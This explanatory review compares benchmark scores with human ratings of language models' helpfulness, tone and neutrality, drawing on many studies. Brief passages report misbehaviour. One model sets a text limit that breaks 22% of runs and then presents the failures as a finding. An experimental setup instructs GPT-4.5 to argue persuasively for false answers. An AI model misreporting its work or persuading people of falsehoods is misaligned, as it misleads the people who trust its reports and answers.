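# Human evaluation of perceived helpfulness, neutrality and tone in language models, compared with standard benchmarks

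## What benchmarks and human evaluations measure

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to hold a conversation. People who build, buy or regulate these systems assess the quality of their answers mainly through benchmarks and human evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known solutions, and a fixed rule for scoring a model's answers. In a human evaluation, people called raters read or use a model's answers and report their judgments. Researchers commonly ask raters whether an answer helped, whether it took sides and how it sounded.

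Few benchmarks use human ratings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. About 81% scored at least some tasks by exact match with a stored answer, 17% used a language model as a grader, and 13% used human ratings. Only 1.8% relied on human ratings alone.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

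Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A program compares the model's final answer to each problem with an answer key, and the score is the share that match. This requires no human judges, and the same answer always gets the same mark. But it only works for questions whose answers are short and definite enough to store in advance. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review also require a particular output format, so a model that works out the right number may be marked wrong for how it presents it.

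Code can usually be written correctly in more than one way, so coding benchmarks test it by running it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in an open-source project. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. A program applies the change and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit for the problem only if every test passes.

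Such tests can accept faulty repairs and reject correct ones. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says the tests are this strict because developers write them in a pull request (a proposed code change) to check that particular change, and don't need them to fit every possible solution.

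The opposite error is passing code that a developer would reject. Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, as *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out, and a change can pass them all while adding duplicated logic or fragile assumptions. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human developer would, so the finding is more useful for interpreting the test score than for judging what the agents could have achieved.

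Advice on a personal problem can't be checked against an answer key or by running it, so evaluators write a rubric for open-ended answers like this. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels, each with explicit criteria that an answer must meet. The rater can be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that scores answers in place of a person.

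*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants that talk to patients, includes a rubric of this kind for conversational quality. The grader reads a whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 5 on criteria including clarity, suitable length and "tone neutrality". Neutrality here means the absence of moral judgment, not political neutrality, and an assistant that is overtly judgmental about the patient's choices or lifestyle gets a 1. A conversation too short to assess gets a 4 by default, so a 4 may reflect either good conversational quality or too little text to judge.

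### Two differences that usually travel together

A typical human evaluation measures a different quality from a typical benchmark, and uses a person instead of a program to measure it. These two differences often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The *PatientAgentBench* rubric covers manner, which most people would expect human raters to judge, yet a machine can apply it. METR's maintainers were human, but they judged whether code was fit to use. OpenAI describes the same arrangement in GDPval, a benchmark for which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole.

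An older experiment held the quality fixed and varied the instrument. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Instruct*, took the answers of four models to a range of everyday instructions and asked five multiple-choice questions about each, on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. They put the same questions, with the same options worth 1 to 5 points, to paid workers on two platforms and to two language models. (The match was not perfect: to save money, only the humans received the longer guidelines and worked examples.)

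What a score measures does not show whether a person or a program produced it. A human rater who calls an answer condescending is reporting how it struck them, but the same verdict from a model judge is in effect a prediction about readers, and evaluators have to check it against readers' own judgments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing this on a representative sample of answers. It also warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily and away from what they wanted to know. The US standards agency NIST concedes in the guidance it drafted on automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

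### Performance, perceived quality, preference and outcome

Performance is how well an answer meets a standard that does not depend on the reader's impression, such as whether a sum is correct or code runs. Perceived quality is how good the answer seems to the person judging it. Preference is which of two answers a person picks. Outcome is how the answer affected the person afterwards. Researchers study outcomes with separate experiments called human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and without it, for instance with only an internet search.

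Preference and perceived quality are the pair that people most often confuse. Zhang and colleagues give two answers to a question about smelly gym shoes, one with a couple of remedies in two sentences and the other with a seven-item list and a closing summary. Two readers could agree that the list is more complete and the short answer more concise, but still choose differently because one wants ideas and the other wants a quick answer. A vote for the better answer doesn't show how the voter weighed completeness against concision.

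The same gap appears in a large study by staff of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to pairs of anonymous models from a set of 28. Participants compared each pair on four qualities and then named an overall winner, with ties allowed throughout. They declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety but only 10% of the time on the overall winner, so they usually had a favourite even when they saw no difference in trustworthiness. One model, Grok 3, ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. The task performance ranking measures perceived quality, because participants chose their own topics and had no answer key.

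An invented case shows all four measures side by side. An insurer has rejected a claim for water damage, and the policyholder asks an assistant how to appeal. The benchmark's key lists three points: write to the insurer before the deadline in the rejection letter, respond to the reason the letter gives, and enclose evidence. One model answers plainly:

> The rejection letter should give the reason and the deadline. Before that date, you can write to the insurer, explain why the reason is wrong, and enclose proof such as photographs or a plumber's report.

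Another model gives the same advice in a different spirit:

> Insurers generally reject claims for good reason, as a careful reading of your policy would have shown you. This is not legal advice. Rules vary, and nothing here guarantees a result. If you insist on appealing, you must do so in writing within the period stated in the letter, address the stated ground and supply supporting documents. This is general information only and you should consult a professional.

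A grader with the key finds three points out of three in both. Now suppose that ten people read the two answers, rate each from 1 to 5 and pick one. Their average ratings might look like this:

| Measure | Plain answer | Condescending answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance: points in the key | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Perceived quality: helpful | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Perceived quality: takes no side between customer and insurer | 4.1 | 2.4 |
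| Perceived quality: respectful tone | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Preference: raters who picked it | 9 | 1 |
| Outcome: appeal sent in time, claim paid | unknown | unknown |

The two answers tie on the benchmark, which is correct under its scoring rule. Their scores would differ if the answer key included a line about tone, so the tie reflects a choice about what to count. The one rater who preferred the second answer may have found its caution reassuring. The ratings don't measure what happens to the claims, as the bottom row shows. One policyholder might feel foolish after reading the second answer and give up, while another might take its last sentence seriously, see a lawyer and win. A researcher would have to follow the claims to learn which answer gets more of them paid.

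### Construct, validity and reliability

"Helpful" in that table is a construct, meaning the quality that a measurement is meant to capture. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Physical fitness is also a construct. Doctors and coaches can't measure it directly, so they infer it from measures such as resting pulse or the time someone takes to run a mile. In roughly the same way, a rating of 4.6 is a measurement from which evaluators infer helpfulness.

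Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct and not something else. A driving theory test written in dense legal prose has poor validity because it partly measures reading. The insurance ratings may have the same problem. Both answers contain identical steps, yet the raters gave one of them 2.7 for helpfulness. If "helpful" means that the answer contains the needed information, then irritation at the tone has affected the rating. If it means that a worried person could readily act on the answer, the low rating is fair, since the steps sit between disclaimers and are harder to find. Researchers need to define "helpful" before they can tell whether the rating is valid. Benchmarks have this problem too. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were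 contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks offered any evidence of validity.

One classic way to gather such evidence, which the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl set out in 1955, is to look at correlations. Different measures of the same construct should correlate more strongly with each other (convergent validity) than with measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). If helpfulness ratings tracked politeness ratings more closely than they tracked any other sign that an answer had helped, we could reasonably doubt that they measured helpfulness.

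Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms is reliable but wrong, so reliability alone doesn't show that a measurement is accurate. Exact-match scoring is about as reliable as marking can be, although the model may answer differently on another run. People are less consistent, even experts with a written codebook. When second reviewers went over 46 of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues, the average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

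Evaluators use both benchmarks and human ratings partly because the two have different weaknesses. Benchmarks with answer keys are scored consistently, but their questions may not test the quality of interest. Human ratings vary more, but they are the most direct way to measure how an answer comes across to people. They can still mislead, for instance if the rating question is ambiguous or the raters have little in common with the eventual users.

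### Where the ratings came from

Researchers were asking people to rate software long before language models existed. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, objected that most subjective measures then in use had not been validated, and that nobody knew how they related to whether people used a system. Davis wrote questionnaires for perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, and tested them on 152 users of four programs. The final versions had six questions each and reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.94 out of a possible 1. Usefulness correlated with people's current use of a program at 0.63 in one study, and with their predicted future use at 0.85 in another. The correlations for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59. People seem to tolerate awkward software if it is useful to them. However, users reported both their perceptions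 and their use, so the study shows that perceived usefulness and ease of use correlate with reported use, but not whether the programs improved anyone's work.

Programs for scoring machine-written translations and summaries compared a system's output with a few reference texts, often by counting shared words. This fails when many different answers are acceptable. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a weekend activity and the reference text recommends sport. A suggestion of dinner with friends then scores very low, though there is nothing wrong with it. Researchers who study machine-written text came to rely on human judgment, which Popp, Keck and colleagues call the field's "gold standard" in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, citing reviews that go back to 2019. That term somewhat overstates the method's reliability, since they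 also cite work showing that flaws and confusion are common in how researchers run these studies.

Developers then began using ratings to train models as well as to measure them. By 2022, developers of assistants had adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Companies were now training for helpfulness as raters perceived it, so any quirk in the raters' judgments could pass into the product.

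Petrova and colleagues still use Davis's constructs. They map their task performance rating onto perceived usefulness, and their ratings of communication style and smoothness of interaction onto ease of use. But the Prolific participants had spent much less time with the systems they judged than the people in Davis's first study, who reported on programs they already used. The Prolific participants compared two unfamiliar models after a conversation that typically lasted six turns.

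## Whether benchmark scores predict what users perceive

Human evaluation is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, so developers would save a lot of money if benchmark scores could tell them what users will think of a model. The case that benchmarks can't replace human evaluation has three premises:

1. A benchmark scores only what its rule covers.
2. Users' judgments also depend on features that the rule leaves out, such as tone.
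3. Those features vary independently of the score.

If all three claims hold, two models can get the same score while users perceive them very differently. This conclusion depends mostly on the claim about independence, because a measurement can predict something it doesn't measure if the two rise and fall together. For example, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren, since older children have bigger feet and read better. A mathematics benchmark could predict perceived helpfulness in the same way, if whatever makes a model good at mathematics also makes its answers clearer and more considerate.

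### What scoring rules leave out

Almost by definition, a benchmark scores only what its rule covers. Most existing benchmarks leave out qualities that users perceive, such as tone, but evaluators can add them to the rule, as *PatientAgentBench* does by including tone in its rubric.

Benchmarks with broader scoring rules seem to predict users' votes better. *Auto-Arena* (2024) compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across nine models, the correlation with Arena ratings was 0.56 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and 0.37 for GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. It was 0.83 for MT-Bench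 and 0.86 for Arena-Hard, in which a language model grades answers to open-ended prompts. With only nine models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the MMLU figure is consistent with both a strong relationship and none. The comparison was also part of the paper's case for its own automated method, which reached 0.92.

A broader rubric reduces how much human evaluation developers need, but evaluators still have to check the rubric against readers' own ratings.

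Benchmarks also often fail to cover what they set out to measure. For their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts read those that qualified. Common faults included contested definitions and poorly chosen tasks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. About 41% used constructed tasks at least in part, such as an invented conversation followed by questions about what each speaker believes.

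At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review took some or all of their questions from whatever dataset was convenient. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. More than a third of the benchmarks reused earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the questions were in a model's training data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

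The problems continued after 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes reviews of individual benchmarks. In a batch announced in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge another four.

These faults weaken benchmarks as measures of ability. The faults are only indirect evidence about whether scores predict what users perceive, because a poor test of reasoning might still rank models as users would.

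### What else users respond to

Petrova and colleagues summarise two experiments on human feedback that support the premise that users judge more than correctness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters give too little weight to factual errors and are swayed by an assertive manner. Li and colleagues found that people favour answers that agree with their own stance and are less sensitive to errors than advanced models are. So raters respond to qualities that benchmarks with an answer key don't measure, and they miss mistakes that those benchmarks would detect.

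One possible objection is that features such as tone have only a small effect on users' ratings. A person who asks how to make minestrone mainly wants a recipe that works, and may forgive a stiff tone. Davis's early studies of office software support this view, since people's use of a program correlated more strongly with its usefulness than with its ease of use. If competence explains nearly all the variation in users' ratings, an evaluator could ignore the other features.

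How much qualities other than accuracy matter surely depends on the request. In one test prompt from a study of Meta's models, the user asks for a friendlier version of "I need you to stop parking in my space". An accurate but curt reply would fail here, because the user asked for a change in tone.

Style may also improve along with ability rather than vary independently of it. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) found a moderate correlation between medical multiple-choice scores and Chatbot Arena ratings, and a much stronger one among larger models. The paper suggests that larger models write more coherently and that voters reward this. If this conjecture is right, the medical scores partly predict the votes even though voters are responding to a feature the tests don't measure.

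### How closely scores and ratings move together

The parking prompt comes from *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, in which Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) directly tested how benchmark scores relate to human judgments. They scored four versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 160 benchmarks. They also paid 2,104 people to compare each model's conversations with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. At least three people judged each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations.

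Most benchmarks correlated strongly with these preferences. The paper plots the coefficients by type of request instead of giving one overall figure, and the results were similar for three measures of correlation. But ratings for open question answering and for language assistance, the category that includes the parking request, were unrelated to most benchmarks. On safety and on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, the versions that did better on benchmarks tended to do worse with raters. The authors suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor.

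The best-known evidence against the independence premise comes from a study of only four models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a benchmark unrelated to a human rating still has a 1 in 24 chance of matching its order exactly. The study paired 160 benchmarks with 55 human scores, which makes 8,800 pairs, and about 367 of them would match perfectly by chance if none were related. The four models also differ mainly in size. Larger versions of a model tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any two measures of them will rise together.

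Schaeffer and colleagues also report that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations. Any scores for four models, even random numbers, would give this result, because the scores of four models can vary around their average in only three independent ways.

Their prediction test is more encouraging. They fitted a formula to three of the models, used it to predict the human ratings of the fourth, and usually came close. But the formula could use about 150 benchmark scores and was fitted to only three models, so infinitely many versions of it would fit those three perfectly. It is also much easier to predict ratings for the 13-billion-parameter model from smaller and larger models in the same family than to predict ratings for another company's model. They warn that the result may not carry over to other models.

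Studies that draw on Chatbot Arena cover models from several developers. *EQ-Bench* (2023), which introduced a test of emotional intelligence, lists both MMLU scores and Arena ratings for 14 models, and the correlation follows from its figures. *Project MPG* (2024), which proposed a shorter general benchmark, reports the same comparison with p-values that correspond to 12 models. Their results for MMLU differ a good deal from each other and from the earlier one:

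| Source | Models | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *EQ-Bench* | 14 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| *Project MPG* | 12 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| *Auto-Arena* | 9 | not reported | 0.56 |

The benchmark and the voting site are the same in every row, so the choice of models probably explains much of the difference. The *EQ-Bench* list ranges from Dolly, which scored 25.7 on MMLU, to GPT-4, which scored 86.4. Dolly's score is about what random guessing would produce on four-option questions, so voters can easily tell the two models apart.

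The correlation also depends on how well the test matches what people use the model for. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) built models for Basque and ran an arena in which people judged each answer's content, language quality and overall quality. Basque benchmarks had rank correlations above 0.80 with all three judgments. On average, English benchmarks had a positive but not statistically significant correlation, and Spanish benchmarks had none. Some English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations because models that gained in Basque tended to lose ability in the other languages. BertaQA was the only English benchmark with a positive correlation. Its questions about local culture predicted people's judgments about as well as the Basque version did, probably because they resembled what people asked in the arena.

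A benchmark does not always need local questions to match user ratings. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) compared 17 models and found that Arena ratings correlated strongly and positively with scores on ARC, a test of school science, in every language the researchers had translated it into.

These studies refute the general claim that benchmark scores are independent of what users perceive. When models differ widely in ability, benchmark scores and human ratings usually rise together. Among models of similar ability, however, the features users care about could still vary independently of the score. Because of that possibility, anyone choosing between leading models needs human evaluation.

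### Why a high correlation can vanish among the best models

Suppose that eight invented models take a benchmark, and that users then rate how helpful each one is:

| Model | Benchmark score (0 to 100) | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 2.0 |
| B | 40 | 2.5 |
| C | 50 | 2.9 |
| D | 60 | 3.4 |
| E | 86 | 4.2 |
| F | 88 | 4.4 |
| G | 90 | 4.1 |
| H | 92 | 4.3 |

The correlation between benchmark scores and perceived helpfulness is 0.99 across all eight models, but exactly 0 among the best four, E to H. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out A to D, but not for choosing among the others. For example, H scores higher than F on the benchmark, but users find F more helpful.

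Benchmark scores predict perceived helpfulness less well among the best models because those models' scores are so close together. Across the whole table, each extra benchmark point is associated with about 0.036 points of helpfulness. The 62-point gap between A and H therefore corresponds to more than two points on the rating scale, which is much larger than any effect of tone or layout. The six-point gap between E and H corresponds to only about 0.2 points, which a slightly warmer or wordier style could easily offset.

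A formula shows how fast the correlation falls. Suppose that a model's rating is the sum of a part that rises steadily with its benchmark score and a part that comes from unrelated features. Then

correlation = b × S / √(b² × S² + F²)

where b is the gain in rating per benchmark point, S is the spread of benchmark scores in the group, and F is the spread in ratings that the other features cause. (Spread here means the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.) Take b as 0.036 and F as 0.15. For all eight models S is about 23, which gives a correlation of 0.98. For the best four S is about 2.2, and the correlation drops to 0.47, although the other features matter exactly as much as before. With only four models, luck can easily turn an expected 0.47 into the observed 0.

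Among the five models with the highest Arena ratings in the *EQ-Bench* data, the correlation is still 0.96. But those five include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were 16 points apart on MMLU, so the models were not closely matched.

Today's leading models often score much closer together. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led Astra 167 to 164. If the order of the top two depends on which benchmarks are combined, the combined score is a weak guide to which model users will prefer.

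### Where rankings of leading models come apart

In HUMAINE, a study for Prolific by Petrova and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best. At the time, it ranked 13th on HELM, a large suite of standard benchmarks. The researchers call the disparity dramatic and take it as a sign of the gap between technical accuracy and human preference.

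The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two lists cover different models and tasks. If HELM included twelve stronger models that Prolific never tested, Gemini could be first on one list and 13th on the other even if both ranked the shared models in the same order. Ranks also don't show the gaps between scores, so 13th place may be a fraction of a point behind fifth. Nearly 72% of the Prolific conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were requests for technical help, so a model that struggled with technical problems would have lost little in Prolific's ranking. A fair test would re-rank only the models on both lists and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

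Comparisons within the Prolific study avoid the problem of mismatched lists. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second for smoothness of interaction but seventh for task performance, with the same people judging both qualities in the same conversations. Both rankings measure perceptions, not benchmark performance, but they suggest that how a model converses can vary separately from how well it seems to do the task. More direct support comes from experiments in which models trained to sound warmer kept their scores on standard tests.

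Epoch AI has also tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the benchmark index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round of grading that used an expert standard and did not measure user impressions. A model's score was the share of rubric items its work met, and the rubric listed what Epoch would look for in an employee's work. An expert and an ordinary user could easily disagree about the same output. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A specialist would mark this down heavily, while a casual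 reader might well find the report helpful. Both would notice a failure like Fable 5.1's attempt at a graphic, which crammed in too much information.

Models that nearly tie on the index can also tie on real work. In the earlier round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were two points apart in Lee's figures, and both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks. That round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, and the leading models' scores may differ more on other kinds of work. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on the benchmark, although they rated the model poor at software engineering.

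There is less evidence about how ordinary users perceive the newest models. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but that early user feedback was unpromising, and cautioned that it was too soon to judge.

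## Perceived helpfulness

Perceived helpfulness is how well an answer seems, to the person judging it, to serve the user's purpose. Raters who aren't the user have to guess that purpose from the prompt. Unpromising early feedback, like that on GPT-6.2 Astra, can mean that a model's answers are wrong, that people dislike its manner, or that it doesn't get their work done, and only the last is a complaint about helpfulness.

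Perceived helpfulness differs from correctness, satisfaction, preference and actual benefit. Suppose a man cooking for a guest with a nut allergy asks an assistant whether he can use a jar of pesto. A list of pesto's usual ingredients may be correct and still seem unhelpful, because he needs to know what is in his jar. He may be satisfied with the exchange because it was quick and pleasant, whether or not it answered his question. If two answers settle the question equally well, he may prefer the shorter one. The actual benefit, that the guest eats dinner without a reaction, comes hours later.

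In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), participants rated general-purpose AI as more helpful than TestCompass, a tutor that recommends what to test but leaves the programmer to write the tests. However, the general-purpose AI gave them no significant advantage in how many of the requirements their tests covered. They were also not significantly more willing to recommend it, and some who found it helpful gave it a low recommendation rating. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness ratings reflected the convenience of getting the immediate task done.

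### Corrections, refusals and confident errors

Because perceived helpfulness is defined by how an answer seems to the person rating it, an answer can benefit someone and still score low. For example, a woman asks an assistant to polish a message accusing her brother of forgetting their mother's birthday, and the assistant points out that, by the dates in her draft, the birthday is next week. She might be grateful, or irritated that she still has no polished message. If she rates the answer as unhelpful, its perceived helpfulness is low, even though it may have saved her from a pointless quarrel. A researcher who overrides her rating for that reason is measuring benefit instead of perceived helpfulness.

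A justified refusal should also get a low helpfulness rating. Someone who asks how to get into a partner's phone and is refused has not been helped to do it. The refusal is good because it protects the partner, which evaluators need to measure separately, for example with the harmlessness question in *HELM Instruct*. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked people to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Of the ten faults the researchers tracked, refusing a reasonable request was associated with the largest drop in score. People who make unreasonable requests are unlikely to be more forgiving of refusals, so training a model only on such scores would push it to comply with those requests.

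When an assistant makes a confident error, its helpfulness rating depends on when the researcher asks for it. If the assistant wrongly assures a cook that the pesto contains no nuts, he will probably rate the answer as helpful while he is cooking, but not after a guest has an allergic reaction. Both ratings are accurate reports of how the answer seemed at the time. Most studies collect only the earlier rating, because participants rate the answer right after the conversation.

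### Better work and lower ratings

Early ratings can also be too low. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft Research in which a writing aid improved people's work but lowered their opinion of the AI. The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, and 297 completed two professional briefs with help from GPT-5.3. One brief advised a city on whether to give its staff a four-day week, and the other advised a consulting firm's client on launching hybrid work. About half started with each topic, and all participants could win £20 for a brief ranked in the top five.

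Everyone worked with a chat window next to an editable document. For the first brief, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use a "metacognitive scaffold", a set of on-screen controls that made them think through the task before the model drafted anything. After the writer's opening request, one panel had questions about the brief's message, its reader and its intended effect on that reader. Another then listed ways to analyse the problem, structure the text and cover important considerations, all generated for that request. The other 144 people had no panels and could plan as much or as little as they liked. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

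| Measure | Scaffold group | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of first brief (1 to 4) | about 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Minutes spent on first brief | 27.84 | 16.35 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| Sense of control (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 4.09 |
| Mental workload, first brief (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Minutes spent on second brief, no scaffold | 10.78 | 10.62 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the scaffold raised the quality of the first brief by 0.089 points (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.155). This gain is modest, since a randomly chosen brief from the scaffold group would be better than one from the other group about 58% of the time.

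A model judge, GPT-5.4, produced those quality scores by grading each essay on seven criteria, including the strength of the argument and the feasibility of the proposal. In a trial run, headings and other formatting had affected its scores. The scaffolded essays had more formatting, so the researchers removed it before the final scoring. They also paid people to rate 117 of the 594 essays, with two raters per essay. They used ten of these essays as worked examples in the judge's instructions and the other 107 to check its scores.

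The check supports the direction of the result better than its size. Human and machine scores correlated at 0.66, and the judge used a narrower range of scores than people did. On the first briefs among the 107, the human raters put the scaffold's advantage at 0.44 points and the judge at 0.07, a gap that could easily be chance in so small a sample. The human raters saw the essays with their formatting, so layout may explain part of their larger figure. But their biggest gap was 1.2 points, for feasibility, and headings alone seem unlikely to make a plan look that much more workable.

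The scaffold group's lower rating may have been reasonable. They answered the question "How helpful did you find the AI tool?" after spending 70% longer, or eleven extra minutes, on a brief that was slightly better than it would otherwise have been. They could notice the extra time but not the improvement, because they never saw the other group's briefs. Even knowing about the improvement, someone with a deadline might not think it was worth the time. Both groups also rated the AI above 4 out of 5, so the scaffold group still found it very helpful.

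The helpfulness rating is more misleading about the scaffold's later benefits, because participants rated the AI before any of them had appeared. On the second brief, people who had used the scaffold earlier still scored 0.07 points higher, this time without taking noticeably longer, and they gave the model clearer instructions. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other group, although only 159 people answered that survey and the marking was lenient.

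### Capable models and poor decisions

In a medical experiment published in 2026, separate from the review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues compared how well language models performed alone with how well people performed when using them. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised), 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. They had to identify relevant conditions and decide what to do, and some had help from one of three models. The models performed strongly on their own, but people who used them chose the right course of action no more often than a control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

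The analysis traced the problem to the conversations, in which people and models exchanged incomplete information and people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. A model that would recognise meningitis in a full case description may miss it if the user mentions a headache but leaves out the stiff neck. Or the model may list the right condition among several, and the user may settle on another. A benchmark that supplies the complete case and marks the model's reply doesn't test how well users describe their symptoms or use the reply.

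Participants were deciding about invented patients, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. Medical training doesn't obviously solve the problem, though. Goh and colleagues ran a trial with 50 physicians in 2024. Those who could use a language model did not reason about diagnoses significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. (With only 50 physicians, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.)

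Helpfulness ratings would be a poor way to detect that a person has settled on the wrong condition, because the person doesn't know it is wrong and so has no particular reason to rate the assistant lower.

### Confident wording

Users who can't check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. Hosking and colleagues tested this with models from 2023. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. One group of paid raters scored the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

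The paid raters missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may sound more assertive. Comparing the errors the raters marked with those the researchers marked gives better evidence of bias, although the researchers concede that their own marking wasn't entirely free of bias.

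In another part of the study, raters saw some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer, which then affects the rest of their judgments. So asking about accuracy separately from helpfulness doesn't guarantee that raters will judge the two separately.

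More recent work suggests that the problem persists in conversation with a newer model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an "advisor". The advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether it was right or wrong. In the last discussion it always argued against the student's own answer, and it persuaded the student 79% of the time.

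The average confidence of the 123 students in this first experiment rose from 21% before that last discussion to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The model succeeded 76% of the time when it argued for true answers and 82% of the time when it argued for false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

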